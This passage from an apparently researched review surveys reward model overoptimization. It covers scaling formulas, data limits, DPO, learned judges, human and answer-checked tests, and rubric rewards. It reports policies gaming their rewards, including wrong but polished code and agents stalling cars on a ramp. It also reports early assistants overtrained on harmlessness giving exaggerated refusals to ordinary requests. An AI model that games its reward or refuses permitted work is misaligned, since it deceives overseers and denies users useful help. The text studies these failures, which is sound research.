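The peak for reinforcement learning is more sensitive to β than the peak for best-of-n, because its position depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats and the gold reward there is 1.36. Reducing β by a fifth, to 0.4, moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the reward there to 1.79. For best-of-n, reducing β by a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.2, moves the peak only from 4 to 6.25 nats.

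Neither formula can hold everywhere. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at the origin, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails there. They tried alternatives with a finite slope, but these either predicted new data less well or needed an extra constant. As optimization increases, both formulas let gold reward fall without limit. If true value has a lower bound, the fall must eventually level off, as it does in the theory of heavy-tailed errors.

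### Predicting past the fitted range

A formula with two free constants can often fit a curve with one hump, so a good fit is weak evidence for the formula. A stronger test is whether it predicts new results. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and found that it predicted the gold reward well.

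The researchers chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing all the data, so fitting it to the low-KL part of each curve and extrapolating did not test it on unseen data. They found the proxy reward harder to model than the gold reward. It eventually grew roughly linearly with d, but the fitted formulas underestimated it at high KL. Developers can observe proxy reward directly but have no reliable formula for it. The formula for gold reward requires measurements they usually lack.

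### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies produced better gold rewards and less overoptimization. For best-of-n, α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every proxy, and β fell as proxies grew. A developer could therefore use results from small reward models to predict the peak for a larger one.

If α is constant, the curves for all proxy sizes should cross at 1 nat, because log d is zero at d = 1 and the formula gives a gold reward of α whatever the value of β. Larger reward models should have an advantage only beyond that point. Below 1 nat, the formula predicts higher gold reward for smaller reward models, which is another reason to distrust it near the origin.

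More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the data did not make up for the shortage. Reward models trained once on 2,000 comparisons had an average loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times reduced the loss only to 0.684 and left gold reward unchanged, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655 and substantially improved gold reward. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of OpenAI's internal findings and may be particular to their setup.

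*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) uses a ground-truth reward model to score policies trained with several proxies. Policies trained with more accurate proxies typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence. In the first few passes through the training prompts, training on a proxy could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell.

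### How much optimization a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one in their 2026 paper, starting from a simplified model of selection. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. They prove that no policy can gain more, on average, than

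σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The formula combines two limits. The first comes from the KL budget. A policy that moves K nats from a starting policy that is independent of the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K), the same square-root growth as in the αd term. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so its expected reward stays at the average. At best, the policy can choose the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which has an expected value of roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)).

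Raising the KL budget K helps until it reaches the natural logarithm of the effective amount of data. After that, further gains require more comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats (ln 10), which in best-of-n means about ten times as many samples.

That figure comes from the upper bound, and the gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable grows more slowly. Their construction chooses about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which reveals their full ranking. The data term is then log(p√(2M)), so ten times as much data adds 1.15 nats, half as much as in the upper bound, and supports about three times as many samples. The two bounds on reward differ by at most a factor of about √2 when the budget and the amount of data are large, but they imply noticeably different stopping points for optimization.

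The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and these were paired into 300,000 comparisons. Proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, always with 300 per prompt, so larger training sets covered more prompts. Each proxy then selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. Selecting from 8,192 responses corresponds to about 8 nats.

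The highest gold reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training set. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training-set sizes, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Returns to data therefore diminish steeply. On the fitted curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds slightly less reward than going from 3,000 to 30,000, but requires ten times as many new labels.

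The experiments don't establish the exact shape as firmly. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M, without the square root, explained 99.0% of the variation, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the square-root curve. The tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the square-root curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation, though the curve in log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy. The true rewards were not quite normally distributed. In four prompts the researchers examined, low scores extended further from the average than high ones.

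The law describes a ceiling on gold reward but not the decline beyond it. Aouad and colleagues fitted it to the highest gold reward across the values of n they tried, which discards everything after the peak. In the theory, the term min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} stops growing once K is large enough. Their proof of what is achievable also uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected true reward given all the comparisons. Any policy's average reward under this proxy equals its average true reward, so raising one cannot lower the other, but this is not guaranteed for reward models trained in practice.

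The experiments leave a gap for a developer choosing a KL budget. They test how the height of the peak depends on the amount of data, but not whether the KL divergence at the peak rises by 2.3 nats, or 1.15, for every tenfold increase in data. They also stop at 8 nats. The formulas of Gao and colleagues describe a decline, but using them requires measuring constants separately for each reward model.

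### Direct alignment without a separate reward model

All these curves involve a reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes. Direct alignment algorithms dispense with it and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. They start from the usual objective in reinforcement learning, which is the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The policy that maximizes this objective is known exactly:

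π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)

Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + a constant for each prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards, so the constant cancels. Training can then use the log ratio in place of a reward model's score. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known algorithm of this kind, trains the policy to raise the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference policy, by more than that of the rejected one. A smaller λ lets the policy move further from the reference policy.

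Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO overoptimizes even though it has no separate score to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tried seven values of λ with DPO and with two related algorithms, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones.

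With all three algorithms, the policy's win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. When λ allowed a large KL divergence, the policy was often at its best after a quarter of the training data and got worse during the rest of a single pass. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses, was the least prone to this decline and showed little or no overoptimization at 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers saw similar declines with DPO and SLiC on a different model and dataset.

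The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d (√KL), the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve in d, but they don't show that the reinforcement learning formula is the right one. Neither formula can hold far beyond the peak, because both eventually fall below 0% and win rates can't.

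In these experiments, the policy trained on a fixed set of comparisons and never had new responses scored, so the usual explanation for overoptimization, that the reward model misjudges unfamiliar responses the policy writes, does not apply directly. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the comparisons leave too much undetermined. The loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the dataset, which are a tiny fraction of those a model could write. Training can lower the probability of both responses in a pair while keeping their ratio the same, and the lost probability has to go to responses that nobody compared.

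In one example, there are three possible responses, and the data contain two conflicting judgements about which of the first two is better. The loss is lowest when those two are equally likely. A policy can achieve this by giving each of them half the probability, or by giving nearly all of it to the third response, about which the data contain no information, and splitting the rest equally. In a small simulated decision tree with a single comparison, all three algorithms moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

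As the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely, win rates rose and then fell. A drop in likelihood therefore does not by itself mean that training has gone too far.

Overly long answers account for only part of the decline. Smaller models, and models held close to the reference policy, relied more on length when they generalized from the comparisons. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

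### Accuracy on fixed comparisons

Developers often choose between reward models by testing how accurately they predict preferences in held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on such a test would be equally robust to best-of-n, whatever their size or training data, and found weak evidence for this. For direct alignment, however, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship, among models of the same size, between how accurately a policy's implied reward predicted preferences and how often its summaries won.

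Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied this question with language models that compare two short stories and pick the better one. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes on Reddit stories, labelled further pairs of stories. Smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained policies with online DPO, in which the current policy writes two new stories at each step and a judge chooses between them.

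At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the gold judge gave higher ratings to the policies trained with verdict-only judges. When the policy and judge had 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 on an Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into points. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with a reasoning judge of the same size that had not been trained on the gold labels scored higher, at 542.

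This result shows that a test on ordinary, human-written stories can rank judges in the wrong order for training. The best-of-n identity gives one reason to expect this, since the outcome under strong selection depends mainly on the highest-scoring responses. The result does not show that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods.

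### Larger policies and abrupt shifts

In the 2022 experiments, the 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter policies overoptimized about equally, whether the proxy reward model had 12 million parameters or 3 billion. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner, but it moved a shorter distance from its starting point in the same number of training steps. They suggest that a larger policy may differ mainly in imitating the human demonstrations better, and that optimization then reweights its responses in much the same way as it does a smaller policy's.

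Newer comparisons with language-model judges also show no consistent effect of policy size. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained against the same weak judge. The larger policies wrote better answers, but the share of newly rewarded criteria that stronger judges rejected grew at a similar rate for all three.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how soon wrong answers to school mathematics problems fooled a judge. Against a 7-billion-parameter judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached a high threshold for hacking in about 90 steps, and a 0.5-billion-parameter policy in about 190. At a lower threshold, the difference almost vanished. Against a 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy took slightly longer to reach the lower threshold. Hacking was less severe when the judge was initially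 better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but Wang had too few pairings of policy and judge to rule out an effect of the gap between them.

In the direct alignment results, the 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of policy size, because in direct alignment the same network serves as both policy and implied reward model, so a larger network also improves the proxy.

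Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that size had much larger effects outside language. They trained agents on four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed reward functions by hand and varied the number of parameters in each agent's network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. With five of the nine rewards, larger agents earned less true reward. In four of those cases, true reward fell abruptly and the agents' behaviour visibly changed.

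In one case, the agent controlled some of the cars on a road where traffic from a ramp merges onto a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents learned to merge by slightly slowing the other cars. Above a certain size, agents stopped their own cars on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway outnumbered the stopped ones and kept moving quickly, but the stopped cars made the average commute much longer.

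The abrupt cases did not require a badly chosen proxy. In most of the tasks, proxy and true reward were still positively correlated in fully trained agents, though less strongly than early in training. A flawed reward was sometimes harmless. When one Atari proxy rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger agents flew more skilfully and usually scored more points. Model size and training length can also have different effects within the same task. With another Atari proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, a larger network did no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

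These findings don't directly contradict the 2022 language-model results. Gao and colleagues varied policy size only fivefold, and both of their policies could already write competent responses before optimization began. Pan and colleagues trained agents whose size influenced which strategies they could learn, and used fixed formulas as rewards rather than networks that learned from comparisons. But the traffic example shows that a smooth trend can end without warning when a larger policy finds a different strategy, and measurements on two nearby sizes can't rule that out.

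### What a simulated judge cannot show

A gold model only approximates human judgement. Gao and colleagues distinguish the mismatch between the proxy and the gold labels from the mismatch between those labels and what people want. Their experiments measure only the first. The second can arise even with human labelers. In earlier work, a simulated robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it was not.

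The Gaussian model shows how much the gold model's own error can matter. Suppose human value has a variance of 1, and the gold model and the proxy each add an independent error with a variance of 0.5, the proxy's on top of the gold model's. Gold scores then have a variance of 1.5 and proxy scores a variance of 2. For each point of proxy reward, the expected gain is 1.5/2, or 0.75, in gold score and 1/2, or 0.5, in human value. An experiment that treated gold scores as human value would therefore overstate the real benefit by 50%.

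The error can also hide a decline in how well answers serve people. If the gold model and the proxy both overvalue a confident tone, a policy that becomes more confident and less accurate may raise both scores. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated, which would make their simulated setting a poor guide to the real one. The risk seems greatest when the gold model and proxy come from the same family, as they did in the 2022 experiments and in those of Raychev and colleagues. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from a different family than their proxies, which makes shared flaws less likely but still possible.

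The gold model may also become less reliable as optimization moves the policy towards unusual responses. The 32-billion-parameter judge used by Raychev and colleagues agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. They point out that this figure does not establish its accuracy on stories from a heavily optimized policy. When its ratings fall late in training, the stories may have become worse, or the judge may be rating an unfamiliar style inaccurately. Human raters would have to read the stories to tell which.

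Simulated labels are also more consistent than human ones. In the main experiments of Gao and colleagues, the response with the higher gold score always won, however small the difference. Aouad and colleagues tested noisy labels, but their noise was random, so it averages out over enough comparisons. A bias that most labelers share does not average out, and the reward model only learns it more precisely from more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences, and with actual policy training, to future work.

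Changing the judge partly tests whether a downturn comes from the judge itself. In the direct alignment experiments, people labeled the training comparisons and GPT-4 scored the results, so the downturn cannot come from using the same model for both. It could still reflect GPT-4's own preferences. Raychev and colleagues repeated a limited part of their evaluation with a different learned judge, and the results were inconclusive overall.

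## Tests against correct answers and human judgement

Human ratings and questions with checkable answers can show whether a fall in gold reward reflects worse responses. But ratings are expensive and checkable answers exist only for some tasks, so these tests mostly cover weaker optimization than simulated tests do.

### Summaries optimized too far

Two years before Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in judged quality with a simulated judge, Stiennon and colleagues found it with human judges. They used PPO to train a series of summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. One policy moved about 250 nats from the reference policy. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

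Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' ratings fell below the reward model's predictions and then declined, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Labelers make mistakes too, but if the optimized summaries had misled them, they would have rated those summaries too highly, which would have made the decline look smaller.

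The experiment doesn't show which flaw the policies exploited, but one known flaw is a bias toward longer summaries. In a separate test, people edited summaries to improve them. When the edit made a summary longer, the larger reward model and human judges both preferred the new version about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred it about three quarters of the time, but the reward model only about two thirds.

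Stiennon and colleagues also tested best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post, a KL divergence of 6.6 nats. They selected summaries using three reward models and ROUGE, an older metric that measures word overlap with a human-written summary. With ROUGE, labelers' ratings peaked sooner and at a much lower level, then declined faster. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised policies, but in only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback. The reward models still matched labelers' preferences in 62% of these latter comparisons.

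### Scoring a policy with a second reward model

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) looked for the same problem in Anthropic's early chat assistants. To avoid collecting new human comparisons, they split their existing ones in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

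The reward model used for training and a second reward model gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave higher scores than the second. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually received low scores from the largest one.

The second reward model can detect errors caused by chance features of the first half of the data. But it is likely to share any errors caused by the labelers' common biases, which is why Bai and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive. A gap between the two scores also doesn't mean that quality has fallen, because both scores can still be rising when the gap appears.

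For their final models, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with checkpoints from the training run and choose between the checkpoints' replies. The models improved substantially during training, but by less than the reward model predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because the two measurements used different conversations. The predictions came from single replies to conversations that other models had begun, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models being tested. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions were much closer to their choices.

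Another part may come from adding up score differences. If checkpoint A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that A beats C 98% of the time. The real preference for A over C may be weaker, even if both 2-point differences are accurate. Only what remains after accounting for these two effects is evidence that the policy exploited the reward model.

Crowdworkers also rated best-of-n with 1, 4, 16 and 64 responses, and preferred the larger values, so there was no sign of a peak.

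The clearest overoptimization in the project concerned harmlessness. Some earlier policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores were still ordinary. Bai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two replies, so the data contained little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Refusing was easy to learn and scored well. A single average reward would have hidden that the policy was overoptimized for harmlessness and underoptimized for helpfulness.

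The final reward model was also less accurate on optimized responses. Its preferences matched those of crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between ordinary responses, 70% between best-of-n winners and 67% between responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. This may only be because better responses are harder to tell apart, but when Bai and colleagues replaced two thirds of a training set with comparisons from these optimized models, without changing its size, crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policy.

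### Sixty-five pairings of task and reward model

Checkable answers make it possible to test many more reward models than human ratings, which cover only a few. Gui and colleagues used public pools of responses to five kinds of task: competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro), instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) and short Python programs (MBPP+). Each task had about 500 prompts with 32 responses each, written by four language models. Thirteen learned reward models scored every response, giving 65 pairings of task and reward model.

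For each pairing, they compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses with the share among all 32. A reward model fails this test if the share is lower among the top four. Six pairings failed, all on MBPP+.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Best n | Correctness lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | 2 | 4.3 points |
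| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | 1 | 16.5 points |

Rank accuracy measures how well a reward model puts correct responses above incorrect ones, and 0.5 is chance. All six were close to chance or below it. In four cases the best n was 1, so using the reward model to choose among two or more draws gave worse results than taking a single draw. These reward models rank responses poorly to begin with, and harder selection makes the results worse. Of the 13 reward models, only Eurus-7B had a statistically clear rise and fall on any task, and its peak came at just two draws. Size did not prevent these failures, since Nemotron has 340 billion parameters.

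The incorrect programs with high scores looked more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function and include documentation, but less likely to contain examples or assertions. These are correlations within one pool of responses, so they don't show which features caused the high scores.

The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. The four responses that Eurus-7B scored highest were 13 percentage points better than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them and 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five failing reward models also did better than average on some models' programs and worse on others'. A safe n therefore depends on the policy as well as on the task and the reward model.

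### Removing the question

In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues varied only whether the reward model was given the question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers with and without the question. With the question included, none of the eight curves (one per reward model on each problem set) had a statistically clear downturn.

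Removing the question led to a decline in correctness in one case, the Tulu-3 8B reward model on MATH-500. The peak moved from n = 64 to n = 4, and correctness at n = 256 was 6.0 percentage points below that peak, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 8.8. Two further tests count against the obvious explanation that the reward model couldn't judge an answer without knowing the question. One replaced the question with a fixed note saying that it had been omitted, and the other paired each answer with the wrong question.

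| Reward model | What it saw | Rank accuracy | Peak n | Correctness lost by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | Question and answer | 0.74 | 64 | 0.5 points (unclear) |
| Tulu-3 8B | Answer alone | 0.58 | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Tulu-3 8B | Note and answer | 0.70 | 96 | 0.8 points (unclear) |
| Tulu-3 8B | Wrong question and answer | 0.61 | 16 | 1.0 points (unclear) |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Question and answer | 0.81 | 256 | none |
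| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Answer alone | 0.80 | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Note and answer | 0.79 | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Wrong question and answer | 0.64 | 8 | 2.3 points (unclear) |

A loss is marked unclear if its interval includes zero. Tulu did almost as well with the note as with the real question, even though the note added no information about the question. With the note, the answer stayed in the assistant's place in the conversation, whereas the answer-alone test put it where the user's message normally goes. The failure in the answer-alone test therefore seems to depend at least partly on this unusual format, and changing how a reward model receives its input could cause similar failures.

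Grading may account for part of the measured loss. The grader looked for a final answer in a box, the usual convention for these problems. In the failing condition, the top 1% of answers by score were 2.6 percentage points less likely than the rest to contain a box, and their correctness was 3.1 points below average. Some of these answers may have been correct but marked wrong because they lacked a box. The top 1% were also slightly shorter than the other answers, so the familiar preference for long answers doesn't explain the loss.

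### A cap on n, tested on held-out prompts

If a reward model's top-scoring responses are worse than average, a developer can limit n. Gui and colleagues tested this on the public pools by splitting the prompts for each pairing into two halves. If the four top-scoring responses were worse than average on the first half, they chose the n from 1 to 32 that had worked best on that half. Otherwise, they kept n = 32. They measured the result on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the test.

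Across all 65 pairings, the cap raised correctness by an average of 0.85 percentage points over always using n = 32. Essentially all of this gain came from the six failing pairings, which gained 9.2 points on average. About four fifths of the total gain came from the four pairings whose best n was 1, where the cap meant not using the reward model. A softer rule, which picks a response at random but favours higher-ranked ones, did about as well on the failing pairings.

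The check on the top four responses predicted well which halves would benefit from a cap. Ordinary rank accuracy did almost as well, and the difference was within statistical uncertainty. The spread of a reward model's scores, which can be computed without correct answers, was not a useful predictor.

### Beyond the largest n tested

Gui and colleagues kept n = 32 in the remaining pairings, but this doesn't establish that a larger n would be safe. Rare responses that are wrong but score highly have almost no effect until n is large enough that the samples often include one. If one response in 10,000 were wrong but got the highest possible score, correctness at n = 32 would fall by at most 0.3 points, far less than the statistical uncertainty. With 32 responses to each of 512 prompts, the whole pool would contain fewer than two such responses on average.

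Adding prompts makes the measured part of the curve more precise, but extending the curve to larger n requires more responses per prompt. A developer who wants to use n = 1,000 needs at least 1,000 responses per prompt, or some other evidence about the highest scores.

### Do benchmarks predict what happens under optimization?

Developers who lack such pools often rely on benchmark scores. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests whether these scores predict the quality of the trained policy. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, also supplied the public pools that Gui and colleagues used. It measures 12 metrics in 12 domains, using human preferences and checkable answers. To find out which metrics predict policy quality, Frick and colleagues trained policies with real reward models and had people on a public comparison platform vote on the results.

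*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with their results in best-of-n and PPO. For eight strong reward models related to the policy they were used on, benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5. Results after PPO ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. Across the eight, the correlation with benchmark score works out at about −0.2 for PPO results and 0.35 for best-of-n results. With so few reward models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

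The human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations did better on the same eight reward models. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with the best-of-n results but only about 0.3 with the PPO results. The higher figure could be luck, since several benchmarks were compared. The other may be low because all eight reward models were good enough that the small differences between the PPO results were mostly noise.

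*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives a further reason that accuracy might not predict the outcome of reinforcement learning. In the simplest form of training, each update changes a response's log-odds in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − the policy's average reward)

If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write, the policy barely learns. Two reward models can rank all responses identically while one spreads its scores from 0 to 1 and the other from 0.50 to 0.51. Their accuracy is the same, and best-of-n would select the same responses with either. In reinforcement learning, the model with the narrower range produces updates a hundred times smaller, which a KL penalty can easily outweigh. Algorithms such as GRPO remove this difference by rescaling the scores for each prompt. The spread also depends on which responses the policy writes,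 so a reward model may work well with one policy while another policy may learn from it very slowly.

None of these comparisons directly measures robustness, because a final PPO score doesn't show whether the policy had peaked earlier or how much further it could have gone. Very low benchmark accuracy on the task at hand is a strong warning, as the failures on MBPP+ show. Among reward models that are all reasonably accurate, a higher benchmark score is weak evidence that one will withstand more optimization.

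### Why simulated judges show more decline

In simulated-judge experiments, harder optimization regularly lowers gold reward, but Gui and colleagues found only one clear rise and fall in 65 pairings. Different ranges of n probably explain much of the difference.

| Best-of-n experiment | Measure of truth | Largest n | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Gold reward model | 60,000 | 10.0 |
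| Aouad and colleagues | Gold reward model | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers | 2,048 | 6.6 |
| Gui and colleagues, MATH-500 and GSM8K | Checked answers | 256 | 4.5 |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | 64 | 3.2 |
| Gui and colleagues, public pools | Checked answers | 32 | 2.5 |

A test that stops at 32 draws would miss any peak at a few hundred, and it can also miss small declines within the tested range. For Tulu-3 8B with the question visible, the estimated loss on MATH-500 was 0.5 points, but the interval extended to 2.2 points.

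The reward models also differ in quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate human preferences, which are too complex for a network to capture fully. The proxy is therefore weak by design. Gao and colleagues used proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, while those on the public pools had between 1.8 billion and 340 billion. Larger proxies overoptimized less in the simulated experiments, which would predict fewer failures among the newer reward models.

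Results also depend on the task. An answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong, so a change in style that would lower its score from a gold model may not affect its correctness. Selection reduces correctness only if it replaces right answers with wrong ones. Failures were concentrated in code, which suggests that this happens more easily when a wrong answer can look competent, but five tasks are too few to establish a rule. Checking correctness also misses any loss of clarity or tact, which simulated and human judges may detect.

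The largest difference is between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues found a clear decline with human judges when they used PPO, and their most distant policy was about 250 nats from the reference policy. By the usual formula, best-of-n would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt to move that far. This number overstates the pressure from PPO, since much of its KL may not affect the reward. But best-of-n can only return responses that the reference policy already writes, while each step of PPO can make a successful trick more common. The results from the public pools are reassuring for a developer who selects from a few dozen responses with a reasonably accurate reward model, but they provide little evidence about a long training run.

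## Reinforcement learning against rubrics scored by a language model

Much of the recent evidence on long training runs comes from rubric-based rewards, where a language model marks each criterion as met or unmet. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes these rewards as harder to game than an ordinary reward model's score because the criteria are explicit. Policies still overoptimize them, sometimes because the judge makes mistakes and sometimes because the rubric leaves something out.

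### From verdicts to a reward

When all the weights are positive, a rubric reward is the weight of the criteria that a response meets divided by the total weight. One prompt used by Zhang and colleagues asks for the likely diagnosis of a girl with chills, double vision and a congested optic disc. GPT-4.1 wrote nine criteria for it, which gave these results for two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
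|---|---|---|---|
| Names the diagnosis (a blood clot behind the eyes) | 3 | yes | yes |
| States that it is an emergency | 3 | yes | yes |
| Six further medical points | 12 in total | yes | yes |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 2 | no | no |

Both answers earn 18 of 20 points, a reward of 0.90, although only the first mentions the urgent scan that would confirm the diagnosis.

A tie like this matters because GRPO learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every response scores 0.90, all the results are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Suppose instead that 15 of 16 responses score 0.90, and the judge wrongly credits the last one with advising a doctor's visit, so that it scores 1.00. That response ends up 3.9 standard deviations above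 the average, and the judge's mistake alone sets the direction of the update from this group. A false verdict on a criterion of weight 1 would have the same effect, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the difference.

### A weak and a strong training judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. Three reference judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the responses with the same rubrics, but their grades were not used as rewards.

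On responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92.1% of criteria in each subject.

To find out how much of the policy's progress was spurious, the researchers graded its responses to 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. They looked at new passes, meaning criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these passes, by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

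exploitation rate = (weight of new passes that all three reject) / (weight of all new passes)

If the policy gains new passes worth 40 points and the reference judges reject 16 of those points, the rate is 40%. A pass counts as rejected only if every reference judge rejects it, so the measure is conservative.

| Subject | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
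| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate is the share of new passes that are false, so it can rise because false passes increase or because genuine ones decrease. If genuine new passes fall from 60 points to 20 while false ones stay at 40, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. Part of the starting level may also be noise, since an inconsistent judge can fail a criterion at one check and pass it at the next even if the response hasn't improved. The trend and the difference between the two judges are therefore more informative than the level.

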